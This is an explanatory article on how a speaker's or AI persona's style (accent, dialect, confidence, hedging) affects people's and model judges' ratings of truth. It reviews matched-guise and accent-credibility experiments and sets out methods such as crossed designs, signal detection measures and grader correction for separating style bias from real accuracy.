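# How a Speaker's or AI Persona's Style Affects Judgements of Truth and Factual Accuracy

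## Speaking style, truth ratings and the matched-guise test

Speaking style is how a person words and voices a claim, as distinct from what the claim asserts. When two people state the same fact with different dialects, accents or degrees of confidence, listeners may believe one more readily than the other. Social psychologists and linguists have run experiments on such differences since the late 1950s. The subject now includes language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies and users can choose how a model sounds and some models grade the answers of others.

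*Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (Lev-Ari and Keysar, 2010) gives the trivia claim that ants don't sleep as an example. Speakers can make this same claim in different styles. The plain version is "Ants don't sleep." A speaker of one of the many English dialects in which two negatives reinforce each other might say "Ants don't never sleep." A very confident speaker might say "Ants do not sleep, and there is no doubt about it."

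A judge could still rate the three differently. Someone who does not speak the dialect may need a little more effort to follow it, and people tend to take ease of understanding, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign of truth. The double negative may also remind the judge of a group they consider badly educated. Confidence can be real evidence, because a speaker who knows the facts has more reason to sound sure, so a judge who rates the confident version higher is not necessarily making a mistake. But a lower rating for the double negative is much harder to defend, at least when the judge knows that the speaker is only reading out a sentence someone else wrote.

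A *dialect* is a variety of a language with its own grammar and vocabulary, tied to a region or social group. An *accent* is only a way of pronouncing a language, so a person can speak standard English with a strong Scottish accent. A *register* is the variety of language that suits a situation. A doctor, for example, uses a technical register with colleagues and a casual one at home. A *persona* is the character or manner that a language model adopts because of its instructions or training, and it may include a dialect or a register. A *guise* is one of several versions of a message that have the same content but are spoken or written differently, like the sentences about ants.

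### The Montreal experiment

Wallace Lambert, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, published the first matched-guise test in 1960 with Hodgson, Gardner and Fillenbaum, in *Evaluational Reactions to Spoken Languages*. They wanted to know how the city's English and French speakers saw each other. According to Kircher (2014), in *Thirty Years After Bill 101*, the English-speaking minority then held a disproportionate share of the well-paid jobs, and French speakers had to learn English to get ahead. Direct questions about the other group would have invited polite answers. *Judging Personality from Language Usage*, a study that Tucker and Lambert presented in 1968, argues for the indirect method on the grounds that it seems to bring out more personal reactions than a questionnaire does.

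Lambert's group used a passage of French philosophical prose, about two and a half minutes long, and a fluent English translation of it. Four bilingual men each recorded both versions, and two other men recorded one version each as fillers. The experimenters played the ten recordings in alternating French and English order, fillers first, and kept each bilingual man's two guises as far apart as they could. They told the listeners to expect ten different men, all reading the same passage. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* quotes this protocol at length. The cover story, which Kircher quotes, was that the study was about how far a voice alone determines what people think of a speaker, as with a stranger on the radio. The group tested 130 listeners in 1958 and 1959, all young Montrealers, with an average age of 18.5.

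Each listener rated each voice on personality traits such as intelligence and dependability, using six-point scales from "very little" to "very much". For each trait, the researchers subtracted a man's rating in French from his rating in English, according to *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* (Preston, 1963), a McGill thesis that followed up the experiment. A score of +3 on intelligence meant that the listener had rated the man three points higher when he spoke English.

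A little algebra shows why they subtracted. Suppose that a rating is the sum of three parts: *v* for the speaker's voice, *g* for the language and *c* for the passage. The difference between one man's two guises is then

(*v* + *g*_English + *c*) − (*v* + *g*_French + *c*) = *g*_English − *g*_French.

The voice and the passage cancel, and what remains is the effect of the language.

Both groups of listeners rated the English guises higher overall. *Language Attitudes* (Giles, 2011) reports that the advantage was clearest on traits linked to worldly success, such as intelligence and ambition. French-speaking listeners marked the French guises down even further than English speakers did. Schiffman notes in a course handout on language policy that French-speaking listeners nevertheless rated the French guises higher on religiosity and kindness. Listeners' stated attitudes towards the two groups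 generally correlated only weakly with their ratings. Lambert's group concluded that they had found a stereotype shared across the whole city, even by the people it targeted.

Later history fits that reading. In 1977 Quebec passed a law that made French the main language of work and education. Genesee and Holobow ran a matched-guise test on 111 young Montrealers in 1984. By Kircher's account, both groups still gave English more status, but the French speakers now rated the two languages equally on solidarity, the sense of attachment and belonging. The standing of French in the city had changed a great deal in twenty-five years, though its sounds had presumably changed very little.

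Preston listed several weaknesses in the original design. One of the four men spoke Parisian French in his French guise, and another spoke a lower-class Canadian French "of the bush", while every English guise was middle-class. Some of the gap may therefore reflect class. Preston also doubted that using the same speaker always controls for voice, because a man who switches language may also change his pitch or pace and sound less intelligent for that reason. To address this, he recruited eight speakers, four of them women, who habitually used both languages in similar settings. The results from 172 listeners were more mixed. English-speaking listeners tended to favour the men in English and the women in French.

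Soukup questions the test's reliance on disguise. Lambert's group reported no sign that anyone had recognised a repeated voice, but she points out that they offered no direct evidence for this, such as the results of asking listeners. She also describes a trial run in Oman, where a man rated recordings of his aunt speaking Arabic and Baluchi, a minority language there. He recognised her at once but still rated her as sounding much less educated, though slightly more likeable, in Baluchi. A single case is weak evidence, but it does show that a listener can know two guises come from one person and still rate them differently. Soukup went on to develop an "open-guise" version of the test, which does not hide that the guises come from the same speaker.

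### Different speakers, and guises in writing

Few people can speak four regional dialects convincingly, so researchers who want to compare many varieties, or varieties from places far apart, often record a different native speaker for each one. This is called the verbal-guise test. Campbell-Kibler, in *Methods for exploring the social consequences of listening*, says that this makes the performances more believable but makes it harder to be sure that the varieties themselves cause the differences in rating. In the terms used above, the subtraction now leaves (*v*₁ − *v*₂) + (*g*₁ − *g*₂), and a single pair of recordings isn't enough to separate the two differences.

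Differences between individual speakers can be large. Preston compared pairs of speakers of the same sex who spoke the same kind of French, and with one exception he found almost twice as many significant differences between the two people as between the two languages. A verbal-guise study with one speaker per accent could therefore easily report a difference between two individuals as a difference between two accents. Using several speakers for each variety and averaging their ratings reduces the problem but does not remove it. Lev-Ari and Keysar, whose listeners rated truth directly on a line from "definitely false" to "definitely true", used three speakers for each of three strengths of accent.

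*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) tested style in writing, where there is no voice to judge. It used 70 pairs of short tweets that differed only in the spelling of one word, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". The participants, 217 people born in the UK, saw the pairs side by side with the word underlined, so this was an open-guise study. On a 100-point scale of formality, the conventional spellings averaged 66 and the unconventional ones 22. For how careful the writer seemed, the averages were 75 and 33. Participants also guessed that the writers of the unconventional versions were about eleven years younger. Because the underlining drew attention to the spelling, these gaps are probably wider than they would be among people scrolling past the tweets.

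Nguyen and Rosseel then gave the same pairs to twelve language models, with prompts close to the human instructions. (Hofmann and colleagues had earlier tested models with dialect in the older manner, without pointing out the contrast.) When OpenAI's GPT-5 saw both versions together, its average ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That figure mostly reflects the easy part of the task, since nearly everyone finds "2morrow" less formal than "tomorrow". The correlation was 0.52 for the harder part, judging *how much* each odd spelling lowers the ratings, and it fell to 0.17 when the model saw one tweet at a time. People do not agree closely on this either. One person's differences correlated with the average of the others at only 0.25 to 0.42, depending on the attribute. Still, the drop from 0.52 to 0.17 suggests that the layout of a test can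 matter a good deal when a model is the judge.

The other advantage of text is that it takes less work to produce. Lambert's group had to find four near-perfect bilinguals and record them. A researcher today can use a language model to rewrite a sentence in twenty guises within seconds, then do the same for a thousand more. But the researcher loses accent, which spelling can only hint at ("workin" for "working"), and can be less certain that the content is unchanged. A rewrite meant to make "Ants hardly sleep" sound more confident may produce "Ants never sleep", which is a different claim, and a judge would be right to rate its truth differently. The Montreal passage had a mild form of this problem, since translation can also change the content. With thousands of automatic rewrites, someone has to check that each one still makes the original claim.

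### What the judges are asked for

Listeners in Montreal rated the man, and nobody asked them whether the philosophy was correct. Much of the later work also lacks truth ratings. Giles reports that listeners have rated speakers of nonstandard varieties as less competent and less suitable for high-status jobs, have more readily declared them guilty when they were suspected of a crime, and have judged what they said to be of lower quality. Only the last of these is close to a judgement of truth, and a listener can still believe a message they find poor in quality.

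Suppose a chatbot tells a player in a pub quiz whether ants sleep. A *truth rating* is the player's score for how likely the chatbot's claim is to be true. *Trust* is how competent and honest the player thinks the chatbot is in general. *Preference* is which of two answers the player likes better, and people can like an answer for its brevity or its jokes. *Reliance* is whether the player writes down the chatbot's answer. A player who knows nothing about ants may write down an answer from a chatbot they don't much trust, because a guess would be worse.

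To measure *error detection*, the researcher plants false statements among true ones, then counts how many false statements the participant catches and how many true ones they reject. Low truth ratings alone don't show that a participant is good at detecting errors, because someone who doubts everything in a certain dialect will reject more of the true statements as well as more of the false ones.

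Results on one of these measures do not carry over to another. Giles notes that nonstandard speakers have sometimes been rated friendlier but less intelligent than standard speakers, although a meta-analysis he and his colleagues had under review found that standard speakers generally scored higher on both. Even closely related ratings can move by different amounts. When Nguyen and Rosseel swapped two letters in a word of the tweet "I'm available today", its formality rating fell from 67 to 45 and its carefulness rating from 78 to 26.

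### Giving a model a style, and using a model as a judge

A *persona prompt* is text that tells a language model what character or manner to adopt, for example "You are a cheerful farmer from Yorkshire. Answer in your own dialect." A user can type it before a question, or a company can place it where users never see it. The prompt makes different words likely without changing the model itself, because the model produces each word based on the preceding text, which now includes the prompt. Small changes in the prompt's wording can alter the output, including how stereotyped it is when the persona belongs to a social group.

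*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model already trained on a very large body of text. The developer collects examples of the behaviour they want, perhaps a few thousand questions with warm and friendly answers, and a training program adjusts the numbers in the model, called weights, to make similar answers more probable. The model then answers in this style without being instructed to. Because the program adjusts the weights to fit whole answers, including any facts, errors and omissions in them, fine-tuning may change more than the tone.

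A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares answers. It typically receives a question, one or two answers and a set of criteria. Developers use model judges because human raters are slow and expensive. One kind, the reward model, scores a model's answers during training, and the training program then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a reward model scores the confident sentence about ants higher than the plain one, the model in training will learn to sound more confident, whether or not its answers about ants become more accurate.

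## Separating biased ratings from real changes in accuracy

If people give a confident persona's answers higher truth ratings than a plain assistant's, the tone may have biased them, but the persona's answers may also have been better. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used persona prompts to change the tone of several chatbots, and the content changed too. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command model gave a recipe for steeping the berries in a jar with gin, sugar and spices. When instructed to be cautious and uncertain, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. When instructed to be authoritative, it told the reader to boil the berries. If people rate these answers differently, they could be responding to the recipes rather than the tone.

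### Splitting the difference

Let *y*(c, s) be the mean truth rating of content c in style s, where the content is the list of claims that an answer makes. Write c₀ and s₀ for the plain assistant's content and style, and cₚ and sₚ for the persona's. Comparing the two sets of answers directly gives *y*(cₚ, sₚ) − *y*(c₀, s₀), in which the content and the style both change. To separate them, the researcher needs something that neither version of the model has produced: the plain assistant's claims in the persona's style, with the rating *y*(c₀, sₚ). Adding and subtracting this rating gives

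*y*(cₚ, sₚ) − *y*(c₀, s₀) = [*y*(c₀, sₚ) − *y*(c₀, s₀)] + [*y*(cₚ, sₚ) − *y*(c₀, sₚ)].

The first bracket is the *judgement effect*, because only the style changes, and the second is the *content effect*, because only the claims change.

A crossed design estimates both rating bias and real changes in accuracy by presenting each set of claims in both styles. The researcher asks the plain assistant and the persona the same questions and lists the claims in every answer. A fact-checker who sees only these lists marks each claim true or false. A writer, or a language model under supervision, then writes up each list in both styles. Each judge sees a given claim in only one style, chosen at random.

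In an example with invented numbers, a plain assistant and the Yorkshire farmer persona each answer 100 questions, with one claim per answer. The plain assistant gets 80 right and the farmer 60. Judges mark each claim "true" or "false", so the mean truth rating is the percentage they mark true.

| Claims marked true, out of 100 (invented) | Plain style | Farmer's style |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant's claims (80 true, 20 false) | 72 | 84 |
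| Farmer's claims (60 true, 40 false) | 64 | 78 |

The farmer's style raises the rating of the same claims by 12 points (from 72 to 84), and the farmer's less accurate claims lower it by 6 (from 84 to 78). The farmer therefore scores 78 against the plain assistant's 72, despite being wrong twice as often. Someone who compared only those two scores might conclude that the farmer knows slightly more.

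The content effect is the change in ratings caused by a change in accuracy, and here it is much smaller than the change in accuracy itself. In the farmer's style, the judges accept 90% of true claims but also 60% of false ones. Replacing a true claim with a false one lowers the chance of acceptance by only 30 points, so the farmer's 20 extra errors lower his rating by 20 × 0.3 = 6 points. The factual error rate has to come from the fact-checker, because the ratings alone would badly understate the drop in accuracy.

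The split also depends on which of the two extra cells the researcher uses. On the farmer's own claims, the judgement effect is 78 − 64 = 14 points instead of 12, and the content effect in the plain style is 64 − 72 = −8, so the total is still 6. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) encountered the same ambiguity when they measured how reward models respond to attributes such as sentiment and length. The effect of adding an attribute to texts that lack it can differ substantially from its effect in texts that already have it. A study with all four cells can report both splits.

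A speaker's style can be real evidence of how much they know, so its effect on judgements is not necessarily a bias. But when researchers assign styles at random and the judges know this, style is not evidence of knowledge, and the judges should ignore it.

### Credulous judges and undiscerning judges

A style could raise truth ratings by making judges more willing to accept any claim, true or false. It could also make them worse at telling true claims from false ones without changing their overall readiness to believe. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas.

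The theory assumes that each claim strikes the judge as more or less plausible. True claims seem more plausible than false ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge says "true" whenever a claim's plausibility exceeds a cut-off called the *criterion*. *H* is the share of true claims that the judge marks true, and *F* is the share of false claims marked true. Lowering the criterion raises both. The judge can raise *H* and lower *F* at the same time only by getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

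The formulas use a function *z*, which turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: *z*(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the curve to its left, so *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

*d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the average true claim and the average false claim, in standard deviations. When it is zero, the judge cannot tell true claims from false ones. *c* is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and is unrelated to the c for content above. A negative *c* means the judge leans towards answering "true", though some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, which reverses the interpretation.

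In the invented example, judges who read the plain assistant's claims in the plain style accept 64 of the 80 true ones and 8 of the 20 false ones. That makes *H* = 0.80 and *F* = 0.40, with *z* values of 0.84 and −0.25, so *d′* = 1.09 and *c* = −0.29. When the same claims are in the farmer's style, they accept 72 of the 80 and 12 of the 20, which gives *d′* = 1.03 and *c* = −0.77. The farmer's style makes the judges much more willing to accept claims, but only slightly worse at telling true ones from false ones. The next table adds two other invented styles.

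| Invented style | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Farmer: judges more credulous | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Mumbling: judges less discerning | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.58 | −0.29 |
| Flattering: judges both | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.47 | −0.76 |

The percentage of correct judgements would have been misleading here. Judges assessed 76 of the plain assistant's claims correctly in the plain style (64 true ones accepted, 12 false ones rejected) and 80 in the farmer's style (72 and 8). The percentage rose because most of the claims were true and judges said "true" more often in the farmer's style. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the same judges' accuracy would have fallen from 70% to 65%.

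The right remedy depends on whether people discern poorly or simply accept too much. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, point out that an intervention to sharpen discernment would probably do little for people who accept too much. They also identify a third problem, myside bias, in which people have a lower criterion for claims that agree with their own views. A persona that sounded like the judge's own political side could conceivably lower the criterion only for claims that suit that side. An average *c* over all claims would partly hide this, so it is worth calculating *c* separately for claims that suit the judge's side and claims that don't.

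Real experiments have found both patterns, although not with styles of speech. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people who had to judge news headlines in a hurry became worse at telling true ones from false ones. Their discrimination score fell from 1.44 to 1.17, while their accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 69.6% and their criterion did not noticeably change.

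*Beyond Belief* (2026) tested ways to make language models less susceptible to misinformation. The interventions mostly moved the criterion, *c*. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of them, including an unrelated message, made the model more sceptical of all claims, shifting *c* towards "false" by about 0.3. But they barely changed the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a judge ranks a random true claim above a random false one. On Gemma 2 27B, however, a bare warning raised the area by 0.061.

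The area under the ROC curve is also useful when judges give graded ratings, as Lev-Ari and Keysar's listeners did. It needs fewer assumptions than *d′*, which is independent of the criterion only if the plausibility of true claims and of false claims follows bell curves of the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal widths are doubtful in some tasks and cannot be tested with true-or-false answers alone. *d′* also has no finite value if a judge accepts all 20 of the true claims she reads, because *H* is then 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of claims, for both true and false claims, which makes her *H* 20.5/21, or 0.976.

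*Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* reports the logarithm of another measure, β, instead of *c*. The formulas imply that ln β = *c* × *d′*, so ln β changes with discernment even when *c* stays the same. For the mumbling style in the table, ln β would rise from −0.32 to −0.17 with no change in *c*, and a reader might wrongly conclude that mumbling had made the judges more sceptical.

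### When a new style changes the claim

The crossed design works only if each rewrite makes the same claims as its original, but language models often make changes beyond the one requested. Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite them so that they began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score from a reward model rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A researcher who compared the original with the rewrite would have concluded that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel.

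Their solution is to rewrite twice. When GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had made no difference. A persona study using this method would pass the text in every condition through the rewriter, including the plain answers that are meant to stay plain. The method assumes that side effects are equally likely in both directions. That is plausible for typos, but not for a rewriter that turns "hardly" into "never" whenever it makes a sentence more confident. For changes of that kind, people who do not know which version is the original should list the claims in both, and the researcher should repair or drop any pair whose lists differ. Reporting how many pairs were dropped is also useful, since the remaining pairs may contain unusually simple claims.

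Hedges are harder to deal with because they change both the style and the claim. "Ants probably don't sleep" is a weaker claim than "Ants don't sleep". A judge who thinks there is a 70% chance that ants don't sleep could reasonably rate the plain sentence at 70 and the hedged one near 100, since "probably" requires only that the chance be above half. Another judge may take the hedge as a sign that the speaker is unsure and rate the hedged sentence at 55. Both responses can be rational, so a difference between a judge's ratings of the two sentences is not purely an effect of style.

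One check is to ask all judges the same question, "How likely is it that ants don't sleep?", whether or not the version they read included "probably". They then rate the same proposition, but they may still treat the hedge as evidence, so the researcher should also tell them that "probably" was added to sentences at random. The cleanest option is to keep the claim's wording the same and show hesitation in other ways, such as pauses or a remark like "Sorry, I'm a bit nervous today."

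Hedges affect the factual error rate too. If ants do sleep and a persona answers "probably not", a lenient marker would not count that as an error. The persona could then avoid almost all errors by adding "probably" to everything. The Brier score avoids this problem by squaring the gap between the probability a speaker conveys and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. If readers take a flat statement to mean 95% and "probably" to mean 70%, a false claim scores 0.90 when flat and 0.49 when hedged, while a true claim scores almost 0 when flat and 0.09 when hedged. With these figures, hedging every claim improves the average score only if fewer than 82.5% of the claims are true.

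### Short answers and refusals

Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers for factual errors themselves. Excluding refusals, they found errors in 20.3% of the answers without a style instruction and 12.5% of those with the cautious instruction. The lower rate may not mean greater accuracy, because they noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The samples were also small. The 300 answers covered five conditions, so the two percentages probably represent only about twelve and six answers with errors.

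Length alone can produce a gap of this size. If each claim has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, an answer with *k* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ. For *e* = 5%, that is 19% with four claims and 10% with two. Researchers can check for this by counting errors per claim instead of per answer, or by asking for a fixed number of claims. They should also report how many correct claims each persona gave, because a very short answer can be accurate and of little use.

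Length can also sway judges, though a longer answer may deserve its higher rating if it is more complete. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two sets of answer pairs to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In 50 pairs, the longer answer was padded to nearly three times the length of the shorter one without adding any facts. In another 25, the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that prefers length will choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that prefers completeness will choose it only in the second.

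Refusals have to be counted separately. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the cautious instruction raised them from 3.5% to 24% of answers. Dropping them can make a persona look more accurate than it is. Suppose a plain assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, while a cautious persona refuses 24 of them and gets 10 of the other 76 wrong. The persona's error rate is 13% instead of 20%. But if the plain assistant also got 10 of those 76 wrong, the persona is no more accurate on the questions it answers. Its error rate is lower because it declined some hard questions, which may be sensible but is a different change. An evaluation should therefore compare the two on the questions both answered, and give the shares of correct, wrong and refused answers for the full set.

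### Graders that style can sway

With thousands of answers to check, researchers often use a model judge as the fact-checker. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show why its raw score is misleading even without any effect of style. If a share θ of the answers is correct, the grader will pass a share

*p* = θ*H* + (1 − θ)*F*,

where *H* and *F* are now the shares of correct and incorrect answers that it passes. A grader with *H* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3 overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates it above that. If *H* and *F* are known, solving for θ corrects the score: θ = (*p* − *F*)/(*H* − *F*).

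When *H* and *F* depend on the style, the grader can rank the styles in the wrong order. Suppose the judges in the invented example were a model grader. It would report that the plain assistant is 72% accurate and the farmer 78%, when the true figures are 80% and 60%. Correcting each score with the rates for its own style gives the true figures exactly. But a researcher who measured *H* and *F* only on plain answers and applied them to the farmer too would estimate the farmer's accuracy as (0.78 − 0.40)/0.40 = 95%, which is about twice as far from the true 60% as the uncorrected score.

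Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data, though between two models instead of two styles. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One model judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate rates for each model no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the interval around the new estimate ran from −64 to +53 points. It was this wide because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*H* − *F* was only 0.09), and dividing by such a small number magnifies the uncertainty. A method that starts from the human-marked answers and uses the judge only to adjust the estimate correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

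A persona study can check its grader by having people mark a sample of answers in each style and reporting *H* and *F* for each, with their uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 marked answers were enough to narrow the interval for a model's accuracy to less than ten percentage points, provided that the grader had scored a very large number of answers. If *H* − *F* is close to zero in either style, people will have to mark the answers instead. Some studies can avoid using a grader by asking questions whose answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, which a simple program can compare with a key. However, a persona such as a chatty farmer may never name a letter, so the researcher has to decide in advance whether that counts as an error or a refusal.

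## Foreign and regional accents in spoken claims

A foreign accent could make a claim less believable in two ways. First, listeners who recognise the speaker as a foreigner may doubt the claim if they consider foreigners less educated or less honest. Second, accented speech takes more effort to understand, and even listeners with no prejudice may mistake that effort for a sign that the claim is false. The two effects also need different remedies, since practice with an accent makes it easier to follow but may do little to change a low opinion of the people who have it.

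The idea that people mistake the effort of understanding a statement for a sign that it is false comes from research on processing fluency, much of which used written statements. As Lev-Ari and Keysar recount, Reber and Schwarz found in 1999 that people rated statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" as truer when the colour of the print made them easier to read. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found a similar effect for rhyme in 2000. People thought "Woes unite foes" was more accurate than "Woes unite enemies".

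How easily people can process a statement is weak evidence of its truth, because people repeat true statements more often than false ones, and repetition makes a statement easier to process. When experimenters exposed people to statements where the easier ones tended to be false, people began to judge easier statements as less likely to be true. Relying on ease misleads people when the difficulty comes from something unrelated to the claim, like a pale font or an unfamiliar vowel.

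### Claims read aloud by a messenger

Lev-Ari and Keysar wanted to measure the effect of effort with prejudice out of the way, so they made every speaker a messenger. They recruited 30 native speakers of American English, two of whom they later excluded for guessing the purpose of the study. Before hearing anyone else, each participant recorded five trivia statements supplied by the experimenter, and only then found out which were true. The experimenter explained that the voices they were about to hear belonged to earlier participants who had done the same. A speaker's background therefore had no bearing on whether a statement was true. (The same goes for a voice chatbot that speaks African American English, whose maker could have given the same answers any other voice.)

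The test used 45 statements, half of them true. Three of the speakers were native, three had mild accents (their first languages were Polish, Turkish and Austrian German) and three had heavy ones (Korean, Turkish and Italian). Four native speakers had sorted the accents by how hard each person was to understand. Listeners rated each claim by marking a 14 cm line. Claims in a native accent averaged 7.59 cm from the "definitely false" end, compared with 6.95 cm for mild accents and 6.84 cm for heavy ones. Listeners were therefore close to undecided on average, with ratings slightly above the 7 cm midpoint for native accents and slightly below it for foreign ones. The gap between native and foreign accents was about 5% of the line. The difference between mild and heavy accents was too small to be reliable.

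Participants said they already knew the answer for 6% of the statements, and accent seemed to affect their ratings of those just as much. But there were fewer than 80 such ratings, spread over three strengths of accent, so this is weak evidence that knowing the answer doesn't reduce the accent's effect.

In a second experiment, the researchers told 27 new listeners that the study was about whether hard-to-understand speech is less likely to be believed. The listeners also rated how difficult each speaker was to understand. This time, listeners believed speakers with mild accents about as much as native speakers (7.52 and 7.47 cm), but speakers with heavy accents still scored lower, at 6.9 cm. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that listeners who are warned try to correct for the difficulty but don't correct enough when the accent is heavy.

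Forewarning listeners is easy, but the second experiment does not establish whether it works, because it also changed the order of the recordings. Listeners heard each speaker's five statements in a row, so they could get used to one voice before hearing the next. This could have made statements in mild accents seem more believable even without a warning. Lev-Ari and Keysar say that the two experiments cannot be compared directly. A proper test would play the recordings in the same order to everyone and warn a random half of the listeners.

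Both experiments also used the same nine speakers, and the statistical analysis allowed for differences between listeners and between statements, but not between speakers. The second experiment is therefore good evidence that new listeners would react similarly to these recordings, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to other people with the same accents.

### Whether the messenger design rules out prejudice

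Telling listeners that the speakers are only reading aloud should remove one kind of prejudice, the belief that a foreigner is less likely to know about a topic such as ants. It may not remove a stereotype or dislike that automatically affects whatever the listener is judging. Soukup's Omani listener, for example, knew that both voices were his aunt's and still thought she sounded less educated in Baluchi.

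Lev-Ari and Keysar give two reasons to doubt that prejudice explains the effect. First, their participants could not identify the speakers' native languages. Second, truth ratings for mildly accented speakers recovered after participants were warned that people tend to disbelieve speakers who are hard to understand, and they argue that such a warning should not affect prejudice. Neither reason is conclusive. Prejudice only requires listeners to notice that a speaker is foreign, which is easy without knowing where the speaker comes from. The warning could also easily have made listeners try to be fair to foreigners.

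A better test would separate foreignness from the effort of understanding, for example by making native speech harder to follow. Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, mixed a native speaker's recordings with white noise at three volumes. A separate group confirmed that the loudest noise made the speech harder to follow, but the 26 people who rated the claims believed them equally at every volume. The researchers then tried a background of babbling voices with 12 listeners. The volumes had not differed enough in difficulty, so they used louder babble with 13 more listeners. Again, the truth ratings did not reliably change.

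This is weaker evidence against the effort explanation than it might seem. The groups were small, and every recording contained some noise, so nobody compared noisy speech with clear speech. More importantly, the theory is that people misread difficulty when they don't notice where it comes from, and a loud hiss in the headphones is an obvious source. Souza and Markman suggest that the white noise may have made people concentrate more on the meaning of the sentences and less on how they sounded.

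An experiment can also keep the foreign speaker but remove the effort of understanding an accent, by presenting all the claims in equally readable print. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) describes one that Lorenzoni and others published in 2022. Participants read short biographies of two people, one with a native accent and one with a foreign accent, and then rated written trivia attributed to one or the other. Participants believed claims more when these were attributed to the foreigner. Lorenzoni's group suggested that people credit a foreigner with knowledge that they themselves lack, and are generally more lenient towards someone speaking a second language.

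A third explanation is lenience, which would raise truth ratings where effort and stereotypes would lower them. Truong and Weber (2024), in *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility*, think it also explains their results with children. On a scale from 0 to 14, 27 German adults gave trivia an average truth rating of 6.7 when native-speaking children aged 6 to 11 recorded it and 6.3 when native-speaking adults did. In a separate experiment, 49 listeners rated the same children and a group of foreign adults equally, at 5.9. Stereotypes and effort are unlikely to explain the children's higher ratings in the first experiment, since listeners have little reason to think children know more than adults or to find them easier to understand. But the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and people may like children's voices. Truong and Weber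 also didn't have the same listeners rate both foreign and native adults, so their evidence for lenience towards foreigners is indirect.

### Practice with a Polish accent

The strongest evidence for the effort explanation came from an experiment that tried to reduce the effort. Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021), in *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers*, played eight short stories to 220 native speakers of British English. Half heard British readers and half heard readers with a Polish accent. Everyone then rated 50 trivia claims, 25 in each accent, on a 100-point scale. Finally, they typed out eight sentences they heard in Polish-accented English, to test how well they understood the accent.

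Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, calculated the averages from the original data. Listeners who had practised only on British voices gave the British speakers' claims an average truth rating of 60.5 and the Polish speakers' claims 38.2. Listeners who had practised on Polish accents gave them 58.0 and 43.8. A few minutes of listening to stories apparently reduced the gap from 22 points to 14. Grabka and Lev-Ari calculated that better comprehension accounted for 90% of the effect of practice on truth ratings.

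That last figure should be treated with caution, because the eight test sentences came from the recordings of the stories. The listeners who had practised on Polish accents had already heard the recordings they were typing out, while the others had heard the same sentences only in British voices. Some of the difference in comprehension may therefore come from remembering particular recordings, in which case the first group's general understanding of Polish accents improved less than the test suggests. Also, nearly a third of the narrowing came from lower ratings for the British speakers, which better comprehension of Polish accents doesn't explain.

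The 22-point gap is also surprisingly large. As a share of the scale, it is more than four times what Lev-Ari and Keysar found even for heavy accents. This may be because some listeners misheard the claims. Those who had not practised on Polish accents correctly typed only 36 of the 60 important words in the test sentences. If they had as much trouble with the trivia, they may have been rating garbled claims, which are reasonable to doubt. That would still be an effect of the accent, but a different one from hearing a claim correctly and judging it less true because it took effort to understand.

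Barlow and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2022 with the original recordings. They registered their plans in advance, recruited people in England through the research platform Prolific and analysed responses from 216 of them. The effect did not reappear, and the average truth rating was between 53 and 55 in all four combinations of practice and accent. The result was the same when they rescaled each person's answers, in case some people had used only a small part of the scale, and when they excluded 27 people who had been slow, had experience with Polish or had a mainly non-British social circle.

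This result rules out a gap of 22 points among listeners like these, but not quite the much smaller gap that Lev-Ari and Keysar reported in 2010. The statistical model estimated the difference between the accents at less than one point, with a margin of about five points either way, which is roughly the size of the 2010 gap.

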